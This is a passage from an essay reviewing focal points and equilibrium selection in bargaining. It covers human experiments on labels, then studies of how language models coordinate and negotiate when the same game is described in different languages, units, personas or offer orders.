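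The theory doesn't explain why people choose heads. Either "heads" or "tails" guarantees a match if both players use it, so payoff dominance can't separate them unless one word comes to mind more easily than the other. The theory also explains little about the choice between 60–40 and 40–60, because A and B prefer different descriptions and neither is better for both.

### Matching names and claiming objects

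Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, studied matching games in which all matches were equally good for both players. In one, two people saw the same grid with two squares and several circles, and each assigned every circle to a square. They often matched, usually by assigning each circle to the nearer square.

Labels work less well when the players want different matches. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had pairs choose between two options labelled X and Y. If both players chose the same option, one of them received $5 and the other received $5 or a little more, and X and Y differed in who got the larger payment. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, give the results. The last column shows how often players would match under the mixture that a label-blind theory recommends:

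| Payments for a match | Chose X | Expected rate of matching | Label-blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% | 50% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% | 50% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% | 50% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% | 44% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs made the label useless, and the players did worse than if they had tossed coins. The players whom X favoured chose it less often than the others did. With larger differences, most players chose the option that paid them more.

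Crawford and colleagues explain this with level-k thinking, in which people reason only a few steps beyond a guess about how a naive player behaves. Suppose a player expects a naive opponent to choose its own favourite 52 per cent of the time. Conceding, which earns the smaller payment of $5 if the two match, is then worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60. Insisting is worth 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45 if the larger payment is $5.10, and $2.88 if it is $6. The player therefore concedes when the gap is ten cents and insists when it is a dollar. Two people who reason this way either both concede or both insist, so they fail to match. In this account the label only breaks ties between equal payoffs.

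Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, used a game that looks more like a negotiation. Two players see a grid of nine rows and nine columns, called the bargaining table. Each has a base on the grid, and there are discs with money values in some of the other squares. The players simultaneously claim discs. If they claim any of the same discs, both get nothing; otherwise each keeps what they claimed. Distance from a base has no effect on what a disc pays. The 2020 review compares tables where each player has one disc nearby with tables where both discs are equally far from the two bases. The figures are the share of the available money that randomly paired players would earn on average:

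| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | Discs equally far from both |
|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| £6 and £5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| £8 and £3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| £10 and £1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

With payments of 6 and 5, the label X did not help players coordinate in the matching game, but closeness to a disc raised earnings by a third in the bargaining game. About three quarters of the players claimed the disc nearer to them, including those whose nearer disc was worth less. The effect shrank as the discs became more unequal in value, and was no longer significant for £10 and £1.

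The 2025 paper suggests that the two experiments disagree because players look at different things. In a matching game, they see two complete divisions of the money, and the letters X and Y have nothing to do with either. In the table game, they see objects they might take, and a disc beside a player's own base may seem to belong to that player. A sceptic could say that closeness is then more than a label, because it brings in ideas about ownership. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, reply that such associations are what Schelling meant by a focal point, and that subjects could see that distance did not affect their earnings.

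Labels attached to the players can also strongly affect the outcome. The review describes an experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which a match paid one player 600 points and the other 200. The players reached player 1's favourite outcome 19 per cent of the time when they moved simultaneously, and 62 per cent of the time when player 1 moved first but player 2 couldn't see the move. A theory based only on structure treats these two games alike.

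### Why conflict weakens a label

Unequal payments might weaken the influence of labels because people dislike inequality, or because each side wants a different outcome. An experiment by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) distinguishes these explanations with a game about a couple who must meet for dinner without being able to talk. In the usual story, one prefers pizza and the other curry. In the new version, both restaurants serve pizza, which one of them likes more than the other does. The payoffs are therefore unequal wherever they meet, but neither prefers either restaurant. Inequality did not stop people from using labels, even with payoffs as far apart as £17 and £4. The main obstacle to using labels was conflict over where to meet.

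If so, labels might work better when people don't know they are in conflict. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, expected this and tested it by hiding some of the payoffs. When players knew only their own payoffs, they did no better than players who knew they wanted different discs. They tended to choose the disc worth more to them, although that could not help them coordinate. When nobody knew the exact payoffs, closeness helped more, but still less than in games without conflict.

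Level-k thinking does not fit all of the evidence. In the 2025 experiment, Isoni and colleagues had 100 people play 24 bargaining-table games under a new rule. If both players claimed the same disc, they lost only that disc and kept their other claims. Whatever the other player did, claiming every disc was at least as good as claiming fewer, so anyone looking for a best reply should have claimed them all. The share of players who did so ranged from 35 to 63 per cent across the games and was above half in only four. Most of the others claimed one side of the most equal division that used all the discs, and players claimed near discs significantly more often than far ones. This looks like the team reasoning described by Gold and Colman, in which players ask what would be best for "us".

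### When the two sides can talk

Schelling thought that labels would matter even in open negotiations. If talks have a deadline, both sides must act at the last moment without hearing from each other. If everyone knows that a label would decide the division at that point, nobody will accept less beforehand than they would get then.

The 2014 experiment tested this argument with 312 students, who saw each other's claims on the bargaining table and could change them for 90 seconds. The players put efficiency first and equality second. When there were two £5 discs, the players in almost every pair took one each. Labels could still decide which disc each player took, and in 135 of the 155 pairs that shared the money equally, each player took the nearer disc.

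When the discs were worth £6 and £5, players could divide the money equally only by leaving both discs on the table. Across the two sets of sessions, 100 of 156 pairs gave each player the nearer disc, 51 gave each player the farther disc, and five got nothing, so the label helped decide who got the extra pound. When the discs were worth £8 and £3, the label had no significant effect. In that case, 64 pairs took the nearer discs, 52 took the farther ones, and 37 got nothing.

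Players did not follow the layout when it suggested needless inequality. In one game, discs worth £2 and £1 lay near one player and two worth £4 each lay near the other, so closeness suggested a split of £3 and £8. None of the 72 pairs agreed to this, and 68 chose a split of £5 and £6. Few pairs followed the layout when that meant wasting money for equality. When there were three £5 discs, one near each player and one halfway between them, only 9 of 84 pairs ended with £5 each, and only four of those took the near discs and left the middle one.

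Labels and equality can also produce a compromise. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, which the review describes, two players held four aces between them. The aces were worth £10 together and nothing apart, and each player named a demand for a share of the £10. When each had two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5. When one player had three and the other had one, about half of each group demanded £5. A third of the players with one ace demanded £2.50, while 24 per cent of those with three demanded £6 and 12 per cent demanded £7.50. Having more aces gave a player no more power, since each player needed the other's cards. But some players may have felt that three aces earned them a larger share, so this is weaker evidence about labels than the evidence from the distance between a disc and a base.

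### Do language models find the same labels salient?

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with about 50 people in Amsterdam and about 50 in Nottingham. Each group had answered 14 multiple-choice questions. Some questions asked them simply to pick an option, others to guess what a partner would pick, and others to choose the same option as a partner. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

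The scores below are coordination indices multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The two groups of models are versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, each with about 70 billion parameters:

| | Amsterdam, pick | Amsterdam, match | Nottingham, pick | Nottingham, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
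| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

Models from one family agreed with each other about as well as people did, or better. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three developers, the models were still competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people were clearly better at guessing and matching in Nottingham. Models from a single family score higher because their answers vary less.

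Models scored highly even when nobody had asked them to match, and their scores rose only slightly when they were asked. People scored close to chance when they picked freely and much higher when they tried to match, which shows that they changed their answers to suit a partner. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from similar training, which gives less reason to expect them to match a partner with a different history.

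The models did worst on questions that depend on what people in a particular place find obvious. When asked to match on one of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most people chose Florida, while the models tended to take whichever option came first. People matched on "win money" far more often than on champagne, chocolate, a trophy or nothing, and scored 4.33, while the models mostly chose chocolate and scored 2.71. From a list of years that included 2000, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number.

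Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models and found that more reasoning did not reliably help and sometimes hurt. The larger model often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option on the list, which is a poor guide when each player may see a different order. With high effort and a prompt to consider local culture, it often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league. This was an intelligent answer, but people in Nottingham preferred 2000.

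A prompt telling the model that it and its partner were from the city in question raised the pooled models to the human level or above in both cities. On a question about times of the week, nearly all the answers became "Saturday night", as people's had been, and the matching score rose to 4.74. Most of the models in the main comparison date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better at identifying what people find obvious.

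### A model at the bargaining table

Aharon and colleagues also tested a version of the Bargaining Table in which each player assigns every disc to itself or to the other player. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player receives its value. Otherwise, each player loses 20 per cent of the disc's value.

With k discs there are 4ᵏ combinations of choices, and 2ᵏ of them are equilibria without randomisation, one for every way of sharing out the discs. One of the boards has five discs worth 12 in total, so 32 of its 1,024 combinations are such equilibria. If both players assign a disc worth 3 to A, A gains 3 and B gains nothing, but if either player alone switches to assigning it to B, both lose 0.6. On the five-disc board, if both players give each disc to the nearer base, they get 6 each. If both claim everything, each loses 2.4. If only one claims everything while the other goes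 by distance, the one claiming everything gets 6 − 1.2 = 4.8, less than the 6 it would have got by going by distance too.

The researchers did not run new games with people. They matched each strategy for the blue player with choices that 93 students had recorded in an earlier study by Dor Mizrahi and colleagues. These are the total payoffs over ten boards, whose discs were worth 104 altogether:

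| Blue player | Blue's payoff | Recorded human opponent's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Claims everything | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Gives each disc to the nearer base | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Language model | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

The language model earned more than the students in the same seat, and its opponents also earned more. Its choices were close to the rule of giving each disc to the nearer base. Claiming everything earned blue the most, but only because the opponents' choices were recorded, so they couldn't respond. When both players claimed everything, each lost 20.8.

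Model size mattered more than reasoning effort, which made little difference to either side's payoff. The GPT-oss models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters both earned about 28.5, but students earned only 18.8 when facing the smaller model, compared with 32.0 when facing the larger one. People and the larger model both seem to treat closeness as a reason to assign a disc, so this game tests a cue they already share.

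### A label that only one side uses

Defenders of theories that ignore labels can object that a label helps only if both players see it and find the same label salient. The appendix to the Aharon paper supports this objection with a simple case in which one player finds the first of two equilibria much more salient and the other finds the second much more salient, so there is no unique focal point.

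People from different places respond differently to labels. Jackson and Xing, whose experiment the review describes, asked Americans and Indians to match on one of three colours. Two colours gave unequal payoffs and the third gave both players the same. When the experimenters made one of the unequal colours prominent, Indians were more likely than Americans to choose it. Americans responded more strongly when the prominent colour was the equal one.

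Models and people can settle on entirely different answers even when each group agrees within itself. Aharon and colleagues told models to choose the option most different from the others. On the question about places, the models scored 2.86 for matching, close to people's 2.88, but the models agreed on Ontario, the only place outside the United States, while people agreed on Florida. Mixing the larger GPT-oss model's answers with people's lowered the score for matching in Nottingham by 0.87 compared with people alone. With the prompt about local culture, the score fell by 0.49.

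Equal division depends less on shared associations than a division chosen by labels does. Swapping the players turns 60–40 into 40–60 but leaves 50–50 unchanged, so two agents can both identify the equal division from the payoffs alone. They still need to measure payoffs in the same units, and the experiments with lottery tickets showed that people do not always do this.

The objection shows only that an agent gains nothing by following labels when the other agent doesn't, not that it should ignore them. Suppose A names whichever of 60–40 and 40–60 comes first on the list, while B ignores the list and names 40–60 with a probability of 0.6, as Harsanyi and Selten advise. A expects 24 whichever comes first, because B's mixture makes A indifferent between the two. B expects 16 if 60–40 is first and 36 if 40–60 is first. If B also follows the list and sees the same order, A is certain to get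 60 if 60–40 is first and 40 if 40–60 is first. If their lists run in opposite orders, they never match.

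## Do language models reach the same split when the same negotiation is described differently?

A language model that negotiates for someone forms its model of the game from a text description. Two developers may describe the same negotiation differently, one in English and the other in Punjabi, or one in dollars and the other in thousands of dollars. If such differences change the share a model asks for, even two copies of the same model could make incompatible claims.

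Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, call a description payoff-equivalent if it presents the same actions and payoffs as the original, apart from a known change of names. Harsanyi and Selten's definition of isomorphic games also allows each player's payoffs to change unit and zero point. A model whose choices depend only on the game's structure should choose matching actions with the same probabilities under all such descriptions. Passing this test doesn't prove competence, because a model that always picks the same action regardless of the payoffs also passes.

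Some changes to a prompt leave the game alone and others alter it:

| Change to the prompt | Is it still the same game? |
|---|---|
| Language, names, order of the options | Yes |
| All of one side's payoffs multiplied by ten | Yes, if the numbers are utilities |
| A persona or a story about friends | Yes, if the agent cares only about the stated payoffs |
| Who makes the first or last offer | No |
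| Who knows the other side's limit | No |
| How much delay costs | No |

Personas and stories are the hardest to classify, because a model told that it is talking to a friend may reasonably infer that the stated payoffs leave something out. An experiment by Lorè and Heydari, reanalysed by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, shows how strongly stories affected early models. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, GPT-4 never cooperated when the prompt described a business meeting but cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it described friends seeking a compromise. In a stag hunt, the friendly story raised cooperation from 57 to 100 per cent for Meta's LLaMa-2 and from 82 to almost 100 per cent for GPT-4. These models date from 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

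### Changing the language

Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, ran 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. One was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide 100 units and a responder accepts or rejects. If they don't agree, both get nothing. Every division can be a Nash equilibrium here, because a responder might refuse anything less. The averages were:

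| Language | Opening offer to the responder | Acceptance rate | Proposer's payoff | Responder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93% | 62.1 | 36.3 |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88% | 59.4 | 37.0 |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 87% | 63.3 | 33.4 |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84% | 58.6 | 35.3 |

Opening offers were significantly lower in Punjabi than in English, and acceptance was significantly lower in Punjabi and Gujarati. Final payoffs did not differ significantly from those in English, but their standard deviations were about 20 to 26 units, so a test on 360 games per language could easily miss a difference of two or three units. The two payoffs added up to 98.3 in English and 93.9 in Gujarati, so the pairs wasted more in Gujarati.

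The effect of language also depended on the game. When a buyer and a seller bargained over a price with 20 units to share, the seller got 7.1 units (36 per cent) in English and 8.2 (41 per cent) in Hindi, a difference that was also not significant. In this game, negotiations failed most often in English, at about 3 per cent, while every negotiation in Hindi ended in a deal. In a third game, players exchanged more resources in the Indian languages, but final payoffs stayed close to 30 each in every language.

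Both sides used the same language in these games, so average payoffs can look stable even when the language affects what each side would ask for. Suppose A and B play the demand game, with A prompted in Punjabi and B in English, and base their claims on the average opening offers. A claims 62, while B expects about 43 and claims that. The claims total about 105, so the deal fails.

Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all released in 2024 or earlier, and told them not to reason at length before answering. The rules were always in English. For the other languages, the prompt added a line telling the model to speak and bargain in that language, but the English games had no such line, so the prompts differed in more than the language. To check whether the line's phrasing mattered, the researchers repeated the ultimatum game with two rewordings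 of it and a version in the target language's own script. Punjabi offers stayed lowest, at 37 to 41 units, compared with 41 to 46 for the other languages.

### Multiplying the payoffs

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumption that the units of the payoffs don't matter. In the study, 10,000 pairs of agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with each model playing against itself. The payoffs were penalties that players had to keep low. Each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other got 10. The researchers multiplied all of these penalties by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000.

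The players knew that the tenth round was the last, so in every equilibrium both defect throughout, whatever the unit. The game therefore posed no problem of equilibrium selection, and the players had no gains to divide. But if a model responds to units here, there is little reason to expect it to ignore them in a negotiation.

All five models responded. In the table, the persona effect is the cooperation rate of agents whose prompt included "You are cooperative" minus the rate of those whose prompt included "You are selfish", in percentage points:

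| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Persona effect, multiplied by 0.1 or less | Persona effect, multiplied by 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

The models responded in different directions. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. Six of the ten pairs of models had negatively correlated response curves. Averaging over the five models therefore hides much of the effect, because the average moves by only 15 points across the ten scales while Grok moves by 64.

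The models' behaviour changed most when the penalties were scaled down to decimals such as 0.02 and 0.06. Han and colleagues can't tell whether the models responded to the size of the numbers or to how they were written. The prompt also contained a story about a criminal interrogation, which stayed the same when the penalties changed. An agent that took the story into account as well as the penalties could therefore change its behaviour without making a mistake.

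The effect of scale also depended on the prompt's language. Within every model, the range of cooperation rates was about twice as wide in some languages as in others, and it was widest in English for four of the five models. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts contained contradictory instructions, telling players to maximise a reward while listing penalties, which may explain some of the difference.

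Larger models have been more consistent under a smaller change of scale. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol trade equipment under various contracts. Tripling every amount did not change whether the seller invested or whether the two sides traded. Yao and colleagues didn't test amounts below one, where Han and colleagues found the largest changes.

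### Personas and bargaining instructions

When the penalties in the prisoner's dilemma were small enough, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every penalty scale. The data don't show why, but a suspect in an interrogation might take "cooperative" to mean helpful to the police, which in the usual version of the story means betraying the other suspect.

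Personas can also determine which equilibrium a group reaches. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these, polluting and the equivalent choices for the other roles formed an equilibrium. Agents with personas almost never reached it, even when they could see the full payoff table. Without personas and with the payoffs shown, two Qwen models reached it 65 to 90 per cent of the time.

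The same change had the opposite effect where the environmentally friendly outcome was an equilibrium, cutting the larger Qwen model's rate of reaching an equilibrium from 96 to 17 per cent. The Llama and Mistral models did not move to the polluting equilibrium under any condition. These were small open-weight models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the scenarios involved policy choices instead of shares of a surplus. Even so, the experiment shows that a payoff table does not always override a persona.

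Bargaining instructions had less effect in a market with real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each told Claude what they wanted to buy or sell, at what price and in what style. Their agents then traded for a week without human help, in four parallel versions of the market. In the version that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Some employees asked for a friendly approach and others for hard bargaining. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had stated asking prices about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for this, the effect of the aggressive instructions was not significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less, and aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell. A payoff-based theory would predict a difference that comes mostly from asking prices, because an asking price gives information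 about what the seller wants, while a change of tone changes only the description.

The choice of model mattered more than the participants' instructions. For the same item, a seller represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more on average than one represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The participants had volunteered, knew each other and had little at stake, so firms with conflicting interests might see larger effects from their instructions.

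Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the idea with more control, using employees' unwanted books. Researchers reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent and its owner ranked two books in the same order 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Two agents could therefore reach the same split however the negotiation was worded and still be negotiating from the wrong payoffs.

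### Who makes the first and last offers

Changing the order of offers changes the game, so a theory may give a different split. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Two copies of the same model bargained over a price as buyer and seller. They took turns sending messages, with a limit of two, four or six, and could only accept or reject in the last one.

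With two messages, the side that starts makes the only offer. If it knows the other's limit, it can ask for almost all the gains, since the other side is better off accepting a small gain than getting nothing. GPT-5.1 played this way. When both sides knew both limits, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97 per cent of the gains if they started and 0.4 per cent if the buyer started.

The split should be the same with four or six messages. In both cases the side that starts makes the last offer, and there is no penalty for delay, so it can wait and then ask for almost everything. Most models didn't play this way. With six messages, GPT-5.1's sellers got 75 per cent when they started and 33 per cent when they didn't.

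Erdogan and colleagues scored each agreement by the product of the two sides' gains, scaled so that an equal split scores 1 and a split that gives everything to one side scores 0. When the limit rose from two messages to six, GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.06 to 0.83 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 0.24 to 0.92. If every deal had the same split, these scores would mean a change from about 98–2 to 71–29 for GPT-6 Sol and from about 94–6 to 64–36 for Opus. Grok 4.7 kept most of the advantage of going first. With six messages, its sellers got 99 per cent of the gains when they started and 17 per cent when they didn't.

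An equal split is still a Nash equilibrium in the longer game, although it relies on a threat to refuse a small gain at the end. So models that know the payoffs can settle on different equilibria when the length of the talks changes, even if standard theory would select the same one. Each combination of model, message limit and information had only 30 negotiations, so small differences in these figures mean little.

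Opening prices matter too. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery date and warranty. Each side had its own weights for the terms, and the efficient deals depended on those weights. The final agreements followed the first proposed price much more closely than the weights. The researchers mainly used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

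In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), which tests GPT and Gemini models, buyers paid a lower average price when they made the first offer than when the seller did. Some smaller models, acting as buyers, also offered less than they had in the previous round.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The patience assigned to each side in the prompt accounted for 90 per cent of the variation the experiment produced in the split. Who made the first proposal, how capable the models were and the type of buyer together accounted for the other 10 per cent.

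As in the theory of alternating offers, a side that loses less from delay should get more. But a firm can write any level of patience into its agent's prompt, regardless of how much the firm actually loses by waiting. The stated patience is then part of the prompt writer's bargaining strategy. If both firms misstate their patience, each agent may understand its prompt correctly and still have a false description of the game.

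Liang and Xu also removed conversation and allowed only numerical offers. GPT-5-mini buyers' share of the gains rose from 42 to 51 per cent, while the split shifted towards sellers with Google's stronger models. The contracts, payoffs and private information were the same, so a firm that switched its agents from e-mail to a web form would probably not expect the price to change. A theorist could still call this a different game by counting messages as moves.

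### Who knows the other side's limit

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, varied what a buyer and a seller knew about each other. In one example, the buyer can buy a kilogram of rice elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1.00, so they have $1.00 to share. In each round, both sides send a message and name a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. If they don't agree within six rounds, both get nothing.

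The table gives the average percentage of the gains that went to the buyer when each model played both roles:

| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both | Each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 70 | 32 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 69 | 35 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 | 66 | 37 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 59 | 33 | 44 |

With full information, the splits were close to the Nash solution, here an equal division. When one side knew more, the side that knew less did better in every model, contrary to the theoretical prediction. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the buyer's share corresponds to a price of about $1.30 for the rice when only the seller knew both limits, and about $1.68 when only the buyer did. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side conceded towards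 it.

Cosentino and colleagues similarly found that giving the seller a ranked list of what the buyer cared about helped the buyer and hurt the seller. In their written reasoning, the models identified the buyer's priorities early and correctly, but they used this information to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return.

Between 97.5 and 100 per cent of the price negotiations in *Used Car Salesbots?* ended in a deal, as did 98.9 per cent of those run by Liang and Xu. These high rates don't show that the two sides started with compatible claims, because they could adjust their claims as they talked. Adjusting can reduce the gains from a deal. Liang and Xu's agents took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and because the experiment penalised delay, this destroyed 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gains.

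Deals failed more often when the sides could not adjust their offers. Erdogan and colleagues ran auctions, similar to the demand game, in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 95 per cent of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, but 64 per cent when they knew the exact figures, because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less. Grok 4.7 fell from 97 to 62 per cent.

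In bargaining by turns, exact figures could instead make deals more frequent and less equal. With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached agreement in 70 per cent of cases when it knew only whether a mutually beneficial price existed, and in 93 per cent when it knew both limits. The average equality score in those agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24, roughly from a 70–30 split to 94–6. When agents exchanged two kinds of goods, the direction of the effect depended on the model. Exact information lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 98 to 91 per cent of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72 to 86 per cent.

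### Do better models and explicit payoffs remove the problem?

Yao and colleagues provide the best evidence that language models can reach the same split when a negotiation is described differently. In their game, a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a piece of equipment for one buyer, which raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing, and the seller does better to accept than to lose the sale. A seller who foresees this won't adapt the equipment. The problem goes away if the contract gives the buyer a choice between paying $15,000 and going without. It comes back if the buyer can turn down that price and then make its own offer.

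In an experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, human sellers invested more often under a contract that in theory should not help. They invested in 42 per cent of pairs without a contract and in 67 per cent when the buyer had an option to pay a fixed price but could also make a new offer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never invested in either case, but always invested when the buyer could not make a new offer.

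The pattern of investment was the same across two wordings, two sets of amounts and 32 kinds of business, including seawater treatment. Mentioning $15,000 as a commonly quoted price had no effect, and neither did removing the instruction to maximise profit. To check that the models weren't just repeating a textbook answer, the researchers changed the numbers so that adapting the equipment would only add to the seller's costs, and no seller adapted it.

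These models were therefore more consistent than people, and than the older models in the language experiments. But the buyer in this game makes a final offer, and the only real doubt is whether it should be zero or the smallest positive amount, so a model that calculates correctly will get the same answer from any clear description. In a negotiation with 61 stable divisions, correct calculation doesn't settle which one to propose, so there is more room for wording, order or an opening price to affect the choice. Erdogan and colleagues gave models of the same generation exact payoffs, and the split still changed substantially when the message limit changed.

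Stronger models make fewer plain errors. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-range models and none for the strongest. A simple program that checks each contract for profit could prevent the remaining errors. But it would accept both a 70–30 and a 50–50 split, so it would not help two agents choose between them.

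Cosentino and colleagues required agents to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

Testing a model against itself can also hide the effect of a description. Suppose a new wording makes a model ask for 60 units instead of 50, whichever side it represents. If both sides get this wording and then compromise, they still split the money equally, so the average split stays the same even though both sides asked for more. If only A gets it, A may end up with 60, or the talks may fail. Han and colleagues gave both players the same unit and language, and Yao and colleagues gave both sides the same wording and amounts, so neither experiment tested agents that were given different descriptions of the same game.

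*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by replacing one side with a program whose limits and behaviour are known. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations against it, so any difference in results comes from the model. Almost all the strongest models made a deal whenever one was possible, but they differed in how much of the gain they kept. The same method could test the effect of different descriptions by keeping the program fixed and changing only the wording, language or unit in the model's prompt.

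## What happens when independently designed agents select by different rules?

Many of the experiments with language models paired a model with a copy of itself, so both sides chose in the same way. Negotiating agents from different developers may choose differently, either because the developers gave them different rules for picking an agreement or because training produced different rules that nobody chose.

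A and B can make incompatible claims because they apply the same rule to different models, as when A counts its 40 units in the disagreement point and B doesn't. They can also agree about everything in the game but use different rules. In the earlier example of a law that caps B's share at 50, A claims 66.7 if it uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and B claims 50 if it uses the Nash solution.

The agents may also start from different probabilities. Suppose A's alternative is worth either nothing or 60, and only A knows which. B can demand 40, which A would accept in either case, or 80, which A would accept only if it has no alternative. Demanding 80 gives B more on average if B thinks A is more than 50 per cent likely to have no alternative. B thinks this is 70 per cent likely, so it demands 80. A has no alternative, but it assumes B thinks this is 30 per cent likely, so it expects B to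 demand 40 and demands 60 itself.

| Cause of the mismatch | A claims | B claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different models | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Same model, different rules | 66.7 | 50 | 116.7 |
| Different priors | 60 | 80 | 140 |

All three deals fail. Sharing information might save the deal in the top row, but not the one in the middle row, where the agents already agree on every fact.

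### Why more capable agents may still not match

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, has named two of these problems. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, defines a mixed-motive coordination problem as one in which two agents must choose the same efficient agreement from several but prefer different ones. The prior selection problem arises when players have private information. The standard solution assumes that they know each other's priors, but many priors are reasonable and no rule of individual rationality singles one out. As with the optimists who lack a common prior, experience may not remove the difference in priors, because an agent's observations of others often fit several theories of how they choose. In machine learning, priors might depend on the random numbers used to start training or on which opponents an agent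 met.

Torges argues that greater intelligence would not necessarily solve either problem. In one example, one side makes a final offer to divide a territory, and war follows if the other refuses. The other side might knowingly choose war over a division it thinks unfair, because it has committed to rejecting unfair offers so that it is harder to exploit. An AI system could acquire such a commitment in training, copy it from people or receive it from its developer.

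A and B could discuss which rule is better before they apply one. But when the law caps B's share, the two rules' outcomes differ by 16.7 units, so choosing a rule is another negotiation. A and B could meet halfway, but they would first have to agree that halfway is the right compromise. Torges describes this regress as "incompatibility problems all the way down".

Torges accepts that capable agents might reason together about which conditions a fair solution should meet and settle on one they can both tolerate. But training may not favour agents that do this, and some may have fixed their preferences before they get the chance. An agent could also accept any efficient offer, but others would then exploit it. The argument shows that intelligence can't guarantee a deal, but not that failure is likely, since people face the same regress and still sign contracts. Torges thinks developers are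 better placed than their systems to agree on a rule, because they don't yet know which one would favour them and so have less reason to disagree.

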